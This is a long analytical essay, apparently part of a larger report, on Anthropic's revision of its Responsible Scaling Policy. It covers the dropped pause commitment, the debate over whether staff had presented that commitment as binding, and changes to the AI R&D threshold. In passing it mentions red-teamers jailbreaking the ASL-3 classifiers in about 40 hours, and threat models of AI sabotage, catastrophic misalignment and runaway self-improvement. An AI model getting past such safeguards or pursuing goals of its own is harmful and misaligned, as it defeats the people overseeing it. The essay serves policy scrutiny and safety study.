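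Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this single standard with the table that separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The gap between the two widens as models get more dangerous. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the standard it recommends for the industry for models that could help amateurs make known types of weapon and for models in a position to sabotage the company's work. For a model that could help experts create a new kind of weapon, it promises to advise policymakers and to apply at least ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, but it does not predict that these measures will meet the standard.

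The last row of the table covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should have a strong argument that it would not make even users backed by a leading state much more able to cause a catastrophe, that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause one, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plans for this row are mostly projects, such as research into unconventional security and a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. The company broadly expects to lead the industry, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

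If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are exposing the world to a high level of risk, the new policy lets it continue on the basis of a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models would create regardless. The old policy would have required it to stop. Continuing still involves real procedural hurdles. The Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what the company did to alert the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

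### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it must then do | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
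| Careful competitors | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it does |
| A better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

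In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant, in practice, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Neither duty to delay applies below that level. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but could not speed up research this much, the appendix would not require Anthropic to hold it back, however weak its safeguards were.

If Anthropic reaches this level first, with its nearest competitor a year behind, it must delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained. By its own recommendations, that would probably take security close to RAND's SL4. Karnofsky thought that security on this scale could require a pause of years. The competitor would keep working during the delay, and after some months Anthropic might no longer have a significant lead. It would then be free to resume with the security work unfinished. The appendix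 does not define "significant", so Anthropic also decides when it has lost that lead.

Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one careful and one reckless. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because the reckless company cannot make the required argument. Anthropic may continue, and so could the careful competitor if it had adopted the same rule. A single reckless company would therefore release both from these duties.

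Most of the time, Anthropic may not know how well its competitors are managing their risks. It admits that it will often lack this information and have to rely on its best judgement. But both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so Anthropic will usually be free to continue when it is unsure. The old policy instead required it to apply stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model needed them.

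Responding to the complaint that the appendix was vague and weak, Karnofsky wrote that it was meant to signal intentions and that a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He opposed a stricter rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence about its competitors' safeguards, because the company might then have to take a very damaging step that nobody thought wise. He still saw some value in the commitments if other companies behaved as he expected Anthropic to. A company that had strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own) would publish its evidence or share it privately, and the others would then have something to match. The appendix remained in Anthropic's version 3.4.

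### The company's case

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on all the leading developers. If one paused and the rest did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced the dilemma it cited as justification. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it repeated those words in July.

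Kaplan made the same argument to *Time* on the day of the release. According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki summary of the article, he also cited "the rapid advance of AI". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

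In its fuller argument, the official announcement says Anthropic originally hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching its own models and encourage other companies to write similar policies. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company expected to apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It suspected from the start that it could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, but hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

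Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such frameworks.

The thresholds had not worked as alarms, because models had come close to them without clearly crossing them, leaving Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such a study is finished. Evidence this uncertain was a poor basis for asking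 others to act, and federal politics in the United States had in any case turned towards competitiveness and growth.

This explains well why the thresholds failed as alarms, but it is a weaker reason to drop the promise. Anthropic had also been uncertain about ASL-3, and it responded by applying the safeguards early, at what it described as reasonable cost. An ambiguous threshold made the old policy unworkable only where it might impose requirements the company thought it couldn't meet, so the argument depends mainly on how hard the later safeguards are to achieve.

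Anthropic considered keeping the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Critics had worried about this kind of quiet weakening, and openly dropping the promise was more honest.

### Karnofsky's case

GovAI noted a second justification, from Karnofsky, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic left this justification out of its announcement.

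His account also differs from the company's on the main point. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he described the revision, which he had been pushing for since February 2025, mainly as a way to correct design mistakes. He wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that improving coordination was not one of his key goals for such policies. He also did not think Anthropic had only just learned how unlikely strong regulation was. He acknowledged that people at the company had different stories about what had changed, and said he believed both his and the company's were honest.

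When Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, he had three goals for them. The first was to create a forcing function, a public target that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. The second was to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and the third was to build agreement about the risks and how to address them. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

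Karnofsky supported this by quoting an escape clause from METR's first post. Under this clause, a developer could continue if it thought its competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's policy had likewise always warned that the company might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

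His case against rigid promises starts from the goal of getting the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", a measure many critics would reject. He argued that burdensome rules with small benefits turn people against safety work. A binding rule makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if it rests on good predictions, but harder to do the right thing if it rests on bad ones. Staff who find a rule unreasonable will also try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

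He also gave this as the reason he had felt pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. A Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, so a worrying conclusion no longer carries an automatic penalty, and he thought this would make it easier to be honest. He is probably right, but the penalty was also what required Anthropic to act on a worrying conclusion.

Karnofsky wanted goals that were "ambitious but achievable", and his best example was protection against jailbreaks. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to add classifiers to its live products, keep them cheap enough to run, respond to customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the cloud companies that serve Claude to follow the same rules. Several departments with other priorities had to cooperate. He was confident this would not have happened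 without something like the RSP, though he was unsure it had been worth the effort.

Habryka doubted there was much success to report. He believed that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, a minor inconvenience to somebody planning a biological attack. Another commenter pointed out that the jailbreak he gave as an example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover. One of the people who made that jailbreak agreed and apologized for the confusion. Their team had later broken the biological protections too, but that took about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it. Habryka said he might be wrong and would think about it further. Forty hours is not much for a determined group, but it is several times his estimate, and an attacker would also risk being caught by Anthropic's monitoring.

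The example supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work better than impossible ones. He compared setting the new goals to a runner aiming for a personal best instead of a world record, and doing better as a result. But Anthropic reached the goal in this example under the old policy, when failure could have delayed a model, so it cannot show that a goal works without that threat. Karnofsky anticipated this problem. He thought the old policy had drawn most of its force from everyone knowing that the leadership publicly supported the goal, and that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews would still motivate people. He admitted that nobody could yet know whether the Frontier Safety Roadmap would be as effective as the old commitments.

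### The objections Karnofsky anticipated

Karnofsky ended his post with a long series of questions and answers. Several were about what other companies would conclude if the first developer to publish such a policy was also the first to abandon its central promise.

Karnofsky replied that the promise was doing little good. It distorted planning at companies that cared about safety, and companies that had made it only for appearances would abandon it as soon as it became inconvenient. He did not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting this. He also denied that this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would simply see another company's pause as an opportunity. He would not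 want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

This is a forecast of how competitors would behave. It may be correct, but readers cannot easily test it because Karnofsky declined to name the companies he had in mind. A commenter also asked him whether, if no leading developer would pause alone, he expected Anthropic to go ahead however high the risk was. Karnofsky had already written that the revision did not mean this, but the commenter wanted to know whether he thought it would happen anyway, and no reply has turned up.

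One objection is that Anthropic could have kept the promise until it was about to require a pause, in case the safeguards turned out to be achievable. Karnofsky answered that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, that the new reports and goals needed time to mature, and that the last moment might not be far off. A change then would have looked much worse. On this point, his reply meets the objection. It relies on his own account of work inside the company, but it doesn't require a prediction about politics. The security change eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 aroused suspicion, which shows how a late revision looks from outside.

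Karnofsky was less certain about the escape clause. Anthropic could have written the new policy as a plan for what it would do if it ever invoked the clause, and left the promise in place until then. He conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong. But he thought staff would have been confused by working under two incompatible plans. He also feared that nobody would react when the company invoked the clause, and that other developers would then learn they could drop such commitments whenever keeping them was inconvenient.

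The point about confusion is reasonable, since teams need to know which goals to work towards. His fear about the clause is again a political forecast, and it concerns the clause's most valuable feature, which in METR's version would have made a company say openly that its work had become unsafe. Version 3.0 partly preserves this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But Karnofsky now considered METR's language about immediate and unacceptable danger too strong, and an acknowledgement in a long technical report is easier to overlook than the formal abandonment of a promise.

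Karnofsky also addressed why Anthropic could not keep the promise while publishing the reports and the Roadmap. He thought the Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy because the two would have given staff different goals. He admitted that the reports were not incompatible in the same way, but objected that staff would constantly have to argue either that their models were below the thresholds or that their safeguards were sufficient.

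Some people value a unilateral pause mainly because the sacrifice would make Anthropic's warning believable. Karnofsky agreed that it might, in some circumstances, but in the political climate of early 2026 he expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argued that a proposal to call a race a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader, so Anthropic would have more influence if it kept up. He also thought there might be a very wide gap between losing confidence that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. The old policy would have made Anthropic stop as soon as it lost that confidence.

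That last point is the strongest part of his reply, because it is about evidence and does not depend on anyone's politics. A company that stopped as soon as it could no longer prove its model safe would have little evidence to show the public. But the argument is about when to warn people, and it does not settle whether to keep building in the meantime.

Karnofsky had a private document describing when he thought a unilateral pause would be right, and he said he might turn it into a public piece. Habryka urged him to publish it, but no published version has been found. A published version would be useful even as one person's opinion, since the policy describes such circumstances only in Appendix A. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause, but any company has that freedom without a policy.

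The last of these objections was that regulators would ask for less if Anthropic no longer held itself to its own standard. Karnofsky thought they might dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk, or conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He considered both conclusions mostly accurate, and did not want to maintain a burdensome policy to prevent people from believing something true.

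This works as a defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't show which reaction is more likely. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, a developer that withdraws a commitment also makes that commitment harder to write into law. His best answer would be that no company had ever paused under such a policy, so withdrawing the commitment didn't end an existing practice that lawmakers could have required.

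### Objections from readers

Commenters on the post raised other objections. One challenged the distinction between cautious and incautious developers, which METR's escape clause and Anthropic's collective action argument both depend on. The commenter argued that people call a developer cautious because of what it does, so a developer that responds to a reckless competitor by going just as fast is no longer cautious.

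We found no direct reply. Anthropic could point to its classifiers, published risk assessments and safety research as evidence that it would still behave differently from its competitors while developing AI at the same speed. That is a fair answer about misuse of today's models, but it is much less convincing for the systems in the last row of the table, for which the company does not guarantee adequate safeguards. Its claim to be the responsible developer would then depend on doing more than its competitors, which could still be far too little.

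Commenters also worried about the example Anthropic was setting. One argued that the world is better off with at least one company committed to proving that its models are safe, because otherwise releasing them without proof becomes normal practice. A comment in the thread compared the situation to a meat-eater trying to promote veganism, who will struggle to persuade anyone. Karnofsky had answered a similar question in the post, saying that other companies would feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports and that this mattered more than the wording of its policy. That pressure could improve what companies disclose, but a competitor can match an excellent report without making its models any safer.

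The most specific challenge concerned European law. Karnofsky had written that governments were not close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses under certain conditions. A commenter quoted a measure in the European Union's Code of Practice that lets a company continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The commenter pointed out that laws in California and New York also require developers to have and follow safety frameworks, and asked what further regulation would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise.

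No reply to this has turned up either. Karnofsky's claim looks too sweeping if the quotation is accurate, though he could still have defended a narrower claim, since the quoted measure prescribes no particular safeguards and seems to let the company judge what is acceptable. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from the RSP, so changing the RSP doesn't release the company from any European obligation to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. The official announcement mentions the Code only as one of several rules requiring developers to create and publish frameworks, and does not discuss whether the Code could require a pause.

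Another commenter was astonished that people had written such long responses without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky was too, through his wife, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has since confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale, and a funding round valued it at $965 billion. A promise to stop training new models would be a considerable liability for a company in that position.

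Anthropic does not appear to have answered this objection. A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and protecting a model from a powerful state is equally difficult whoever describes the problem. Such an interest matters more for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as how badly the old policy distorted the company's work or how competitors would respond to a pause. Karnofsky's account of the distortion is somewhat more credible because admitting to pressure on the company's risk assessments did not make Anthropic look good. His forecast about competitors coincides with the company's commercial interest, so readers have more reason to want independent evidence for it.

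Several commenters objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as something it had no part in creating. One wrote that developers help to create political will, and that Amodei could tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. A defender of the company replied that it was already working towards outside checks by publishing its risks, describing what the whole industry should do and seeking independent evaluators. One critic answered that collecting information voluntarily would not stop any company from training the next model, and another found Anthropic's public position ambiguous, citing Amodei's writing and the company's comments on California's SB 1047.

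The defender had a point, since the Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a plan for regulation that becomes stricter as the risks increase. But that doesn't answer the criticism of Karnofsky's reasoning. He said he was sad about the lack of interest in strong regulation, then took it as given when he judged whether a pause would work. He and Habryka also disagreed about how bad the climate was. Karnofsky thought support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of what many people had hoped for in 2023, while Habryka thought it was about what he had expected, or slightly better. Later in 2026 Amodei published essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so a February forecast of how people would receive such a message may already need revising.

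## Whether staff had presented the policy as binding

Readers who accepted Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause commitment could still object that Anthropic's staff had told them to rely on it. This dispute depends on what staff meant when they said that Anthropic was committed to pausing.

Staff who said the policy required a pause under certain conditions could have been describing the policy as it then stood. They could also have been predicting that Anthropic would pause if those conditions arose, or promising that Anthropic would not rewrite the policy to avoid pausing. The February 2026 revision would break such a promise, but it would only make a description out of date or a prediction wrong.

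### What Anthropic had put in writing

In bold type near the start of version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It also wrote there that the framework would "evolve over time", but the updates it described did not suggest that it might remove the pause, or that it might drop its promise to define ASL-4. Mowshowitz, discussing the views of the Anthropic employee Drake Thomas, recalled that version 1.0 had also set a much higher bar for changing commitments than the company eventually applied.

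Anthropic also expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In engineering and economics, a binding constraint is one that limits what you can do, so Anthropic was probably forecasting that the requirements would restrict it, not claiming that it could never change them.

One footnote is harder to reconcile with version 3.0. In it, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic made no promise there about what it would do if a competitor pulled ahead, but the marginal risk analysis in version 3.0 depends on the kind of comparison that Anthropic had rejected in principle.

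Anthropic emphasized the commitment to pause when it explained the policy to outsiders. In the launch announcement of 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) argued that the prospect of a pause would push it to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling", though it also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. The company went further in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, where it wrote that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps "the most notable aspect" of it.

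"Unilaterally" could simply mean that Anthropic adopted a policy without waiting for other companies. But an official who read the statement would probably not have guessed that the pause depended on what competitors did. Kaplan made that dependence clear in a remark to *Time* in February 2026.

The official statements carry more weight than anything an employee wrote on a forum. They also limit what can be concluded from Karnofsky's account of his own goals for such policies, because whatever he intended, the company was drawing a government's attention to the pause.

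### The escape clauses

Karnofsky's best evidence that such policies had always allowed an exit is the escape clause in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after version 1.0. A developer that invoked the clause would still have to test its models rigorously, admit to a danger that was immediate and "not future hypothetical", and answer for the decision to continue.

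METR was advising companies on what they could write, so the clause doesn't show what Anthropic wrote. In the same introduction, METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause and imagined a policy with an indefinite pause for AI that could cause human extinction. It also expected companies to revise their policies, since it asked them not to do so in a "rushed or opaque way".

By the second version, Anthropic's policy had its own escape clause. As Mowshowitz reports it, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. It left this exception out of the opening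 sentence of version 2.2.

The clause makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had promised in writing to pause regardless of what its competitors did. But Anthropic removed the commitment without invoking the clause, so it never had to make the admission the clause required.

### Hubinger's replies to early critics

The best-documented statements by an employee come from a forum thread in the months after version 1.0 appeared, before OpenAI published a comparable policy. Hubinger was a prominent advocate of these policies and, according to the introductory article *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, called them "pauses done right".

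Akash, a critic, complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. Hubinger called this "patently false" and said Akash had evidently not read the policy. He wrote that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear", and quoted the bold sentence and the main requirements for ASL-3. Anthropic had to secure the model's weights against non-state thieves, and world-class experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Hubinger added that he didn't think the existing conditions were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

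Habryka sided with Akash. He argued that the security requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so he could not imagine a case where it wanted to continue but couldn't. In his view, the conditions for going beyond ASL-3 mattered more, and Anthropic had only promised to write them. He compared the policy to OpenAI's pledge to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model. He thought it would be misleading to call that pledge a conditional commitment to pause.

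Hubinger conceded that this was "a relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause". But he argued that Anthropic had "already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances", because it had committed to wait if a model was about to reach ASL-3 before the security was ready. Habryka replied that this was barely true in the literal sense and had misleading implications.

One participant in the thread (Hubinger, according to Mowshowitz) saw "a reasonable chance" that the security commitments would lead Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 traders put the probability at about zero.

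Other early readers disagreed about whether the policy was binding. One summed it up as a plan to take sensible precautions and "pause when they think it's a good idea", which proved a fair prediction. Another wrote that a company could not publish a plan not to scale and then announce that it had changed its mind. This reader expected companies to avoid real commitments for that reason, and suggested asking them for "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead.

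*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* also offered that phrase as an acceptable name and quoted Habryka's objection to the existing name. He saw "a bit of a Motte-and-Bailey", meaning that advocates made a bold claim and retreated to a modest one when challenged.

### What Habryka says employees told him

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to the mast. Karnofsky had used this image in the post. It refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not give in to the Sirens.

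Habryka had been asking employees about a different grievance, his belief that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them denied that it had. By his account, they told him that the earlier promise was vague, if it existed at all, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should absolutely hold the company accountable to the policy's thresholds.

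He acknowledged that the policy had always allowed revisions. But he wrote that people who predicted Anthropic would use this freedom to escape its commitments had often been dismissed and insulted. At most, employees had conceded to him that the company would revise the policy as it learned what worked. None had told him that the commitment held only if other companies made it too.

Habryka's account is fairly good evidence that some employees spoke with too much confidence, and weaker evidence that any of them made a particular promise. He explained why he was having the conversations, and he exempted Karnofsky from the complaint, which suggests he was not blaming everyone at the company. But the conversations were mostly private, he gave few names, and he was relying on memory. "Bound to the mast" may be his own summary, in words borrowed from the post he was answering. An employee who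 told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds could also have meant the thresholds in whichever version of the policy was in force.

Habryka cited Hubinger's old reply as a written example and noted that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, had marked it with an "agree" reaction. Hatfield-Dodds had also introduced the policy on the forum in 2023, writing that he was delighted Anthropic had "formally committed" to it. Neither the reaction nor the remark shows whether he thought the company was free to rewrite the policy.

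Greenblatt had suggested an explanation that does not require anyone to have lied. In a review of the 2023 launch post, written before version 3.0, he guessed that many employees had not thought about whether Anthropic would pause, and that they expected it to behave much more cautiously than he thought plausible, or even prudent given its competitors. Mowshowitz argued that if senior staff such as Hubinger had a false impression of the policy, Anthropic had benefited enormously from that impression, and outsiders should not treat it as an accident. The policy did help Anthropic with people who might otherwise have opposed it, but the company could have benefited from its employees' optimism without having planned it.

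### The argument after version 3.0

Karnofsky had conceded part of the complaint before Habryka made it. In the post, he held Anthropic responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own, and wished the original policy had not given that impression so strongly. He was writing in a personal capacity and was not saying that Anthropic had broken a promise.

A commenter, aysja, thought there had been a promise and that people had made career decisions because of it. In aysja's view, readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely. Karnofsky answered that other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details.

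Karnofsky guessed that there was "at least some truth" to claims about a promise, but was surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen the quotation from Hubinger, who considered it a mischaracterisation. Karnofsky could not recall encountering such assurances himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

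The request was fair but hard to meet, and no list of names, dates and decisions appears to have followed. Someone who took a job at Anthropic, or decided not to campaign against it, because of a conversation at a party is unlikely to have kept a record. Karnofsky had already accepted that the impression was easy to get, so the missing details matter more for deciding who was to blame than whether people were misled.

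One reader thought Karnofsky's earlier writing was inconsistent with his new position. His report on if-then commitments had described companies as pledging to delay development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work through government policy. He had also generally discussed escape clauses, and the report suggested one for cases where a competitor outside the scheme was close to building more capable models.

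Another reader tried to reconcile Karnofsky's views by guessing that he had never wanted Anthropic to pause alone, but had wanted the policy to threaten a pause because the threat would get safety work done. If that guess is right, the policy worked partly because people took the threat more seriously than Karnofsky did.

Hubinger told Habryka that he did not understand what the old quotation was supposed to prove. Akash had claimed that the policy did not make its conditions clear, and Hubinger had replied that it did. Hubinger said that whether Anthropic might later change those conditions was a separate question, and agreed that it could and now had. He added that he had always said the case for RSPs depended on turning them into regulation, and that people should now give that case less weight because such regulation had become extremely unlikely.

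The old thread partly supports Hubinger. Habryka had objected then that Anthropic could meet its conditions at will and had not written the later ones, but he does not seem to have asked what would happen if the company rewrote the policy. However, as Habryka now pointed out, Akash had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, which is a question about what the company would do. Hubinger had answered by quoting a document and telling Akash to read it. Habryka also noted that their prediction market had made no exception for a change in the policy.

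He then offered an analogy in which a LessWrong user worries that the site might share private messages with third parties. Habryka replies that the privacy policy clearly commits the site never to do this, and that the user can't have read it. A week later, he invokes an obscure clause that lets him change the policy, and shares the messages. When the user protests, he says he was only explaining what the policy said at the time.

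The analogy works on its main point. People ask about a privacy policy because they want to know whether their messages will be safe, and an answer that holds only until the policy changes is not much use unless somebody warns them. The details are less fair to Anthropic. The site's user has already handed over the messages and cannot take them back, whereas Anthropic's revision applied to its future conduct, went through a formal process and came more than two years later. A closer parallel would be a site that openly announces a worse privacy policy after users have spent two years recommending the site to their friends.

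Habryka thought Hubinger should have said in 2023 that the RSP did not commit Anthropic to anything. That would also have been an overstatement. The policy governed the company's conduct while it was in force, and Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place because of it.

### Description, prediction or promise

| Statement | Describes the text? | Predicts conduct? | Rules out a rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
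| "Pause the scaling", version 1.0 | Yes | By implication | No; the same document provides for updates |
| "Binding constraints", version 1.0 | No | Yes, that the requirements would hold Anthropic back | No |
| "The most notable aspect", statement on British policy | Yes | By implication | No |
| Conditions "very clear", Hubinger | Yes | By implication, given Akash's question | No |
| "A reasonable chance" of a pause, early forum thread | No | Yes | No |
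| "Bound to the mast", employees as Habryka remembers them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he reports them accurately |

On this evidence, nobody has produced a written promise that Anthropic would not change the pause commitment. The charge of a broken promise therefore depends on Habryka's recollections and on similar conversations others may have had. The written statements support a different charge, that Anthropic and its staff kept describing what the policy said to people who wanted to know what the company would do, and seldom pointed out the difference.

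A commenter who seemed to know Anthropic from the inside, but disclaimed any authority there, doubted that a policy like version 1.0 would ever make a company pause unless it already wanted to. Another commenter objected that this defeats the purpose of a commitment, and drew a comparison to nuclear deterrence, which works only if each side believes the other would retaliate even when retaliation no longer did any good. A pledge to pause might likewise have discouraged a race, but only if competitors believed Anthropic would keep it even when doing so looked like a mistake. The commenter was not sure this would have worked, but said it certainly could not have if the pledge only described the current text.

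Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic's employees to say "intending" instead of "committed". Thomas proposed "committed to under this policy". A forum commenter suggested "Anthropic's policy is to do X", which is stronger than a statement of intent but doesn't imply that the policy will never change. If Hubinger had used that wording in 2023, he would have told Akash just as much about the policy's text, and Habryka would have had little to quote back at him.

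## Changes after version 3.0: thresholds, Risk Reports and outside review

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic issued version 3.1 to clarify two passages that had confused readers. One was the threshold for automated AI research, which a model must cross before Anthropic calls it "highly capable". That label affects what the company must do if its competitors are careful or far behind, and determines when outsiders must review a Risk Report. By July, Anthropic had revised the threshold twice.

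### What doubling the rate of progress means

In version 3.0, a model reached the AI R&D threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to GovAI, this replaced the earlier AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. Anthropic no longer promises the written case about risk that AI R&D-4 required, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

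Anthropic wanted to make clear that it meant a doubling in the rate of progress, which is harder to reach than AI doubling researchers' productivity. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so the rate of progress has doubled only if a single year brings that much.

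Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that. If computing power still grew threefold that year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, as much as they normally improve in three years. Anthropic also points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Version 3.1 also replaced version 3.0's baseline, the historical rate from 2018 to 2024, with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. Staff have to estimate this rate because nobody can observe it. To cross the threshold this way, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains much of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even faster progress. A model can also cross the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive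 cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

Anthropic called the update minor on its updates page but said in the changelog that some of the threshold changes were substantive. The changelog is more accurate, because replacing a historical baseline with an estimated one changes the threshold itself rather than just clarifying which of two readings Anthropic meant. The changelog also lists a third change, missing from the updates page, to how staff use internal feedback on Risk Reports.

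Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause. It said it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, but that wording does not require it to do anything.

### Progress that only offsets a slowdown

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4 because of a question that had come up in discussion. The question was whether a model would have crossed the threshold if AI was doing a great deal of research but overall progress stayed level or even slowed because other sources of progress were declining.

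Suppose the fastest progress before AI began to help was ninefold a year. Chips then become scarce and the easy ideas run out, so the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which is the comparison version 3.1 used. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. The yearly gain would then have to reach 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so ninefold is no longer enough.

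Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, which then speeds up progress further. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect steady progress. Version 3.4 therefore requires that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it could happen. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

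This is a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it works less well as a trigger for safeguards. In the example, AI already accounts for half of the progress, measured in normal years. If the chip shortage ended, the hidden acceleration could quickly become visible. The policy would not have treated the model as highly capable until then.

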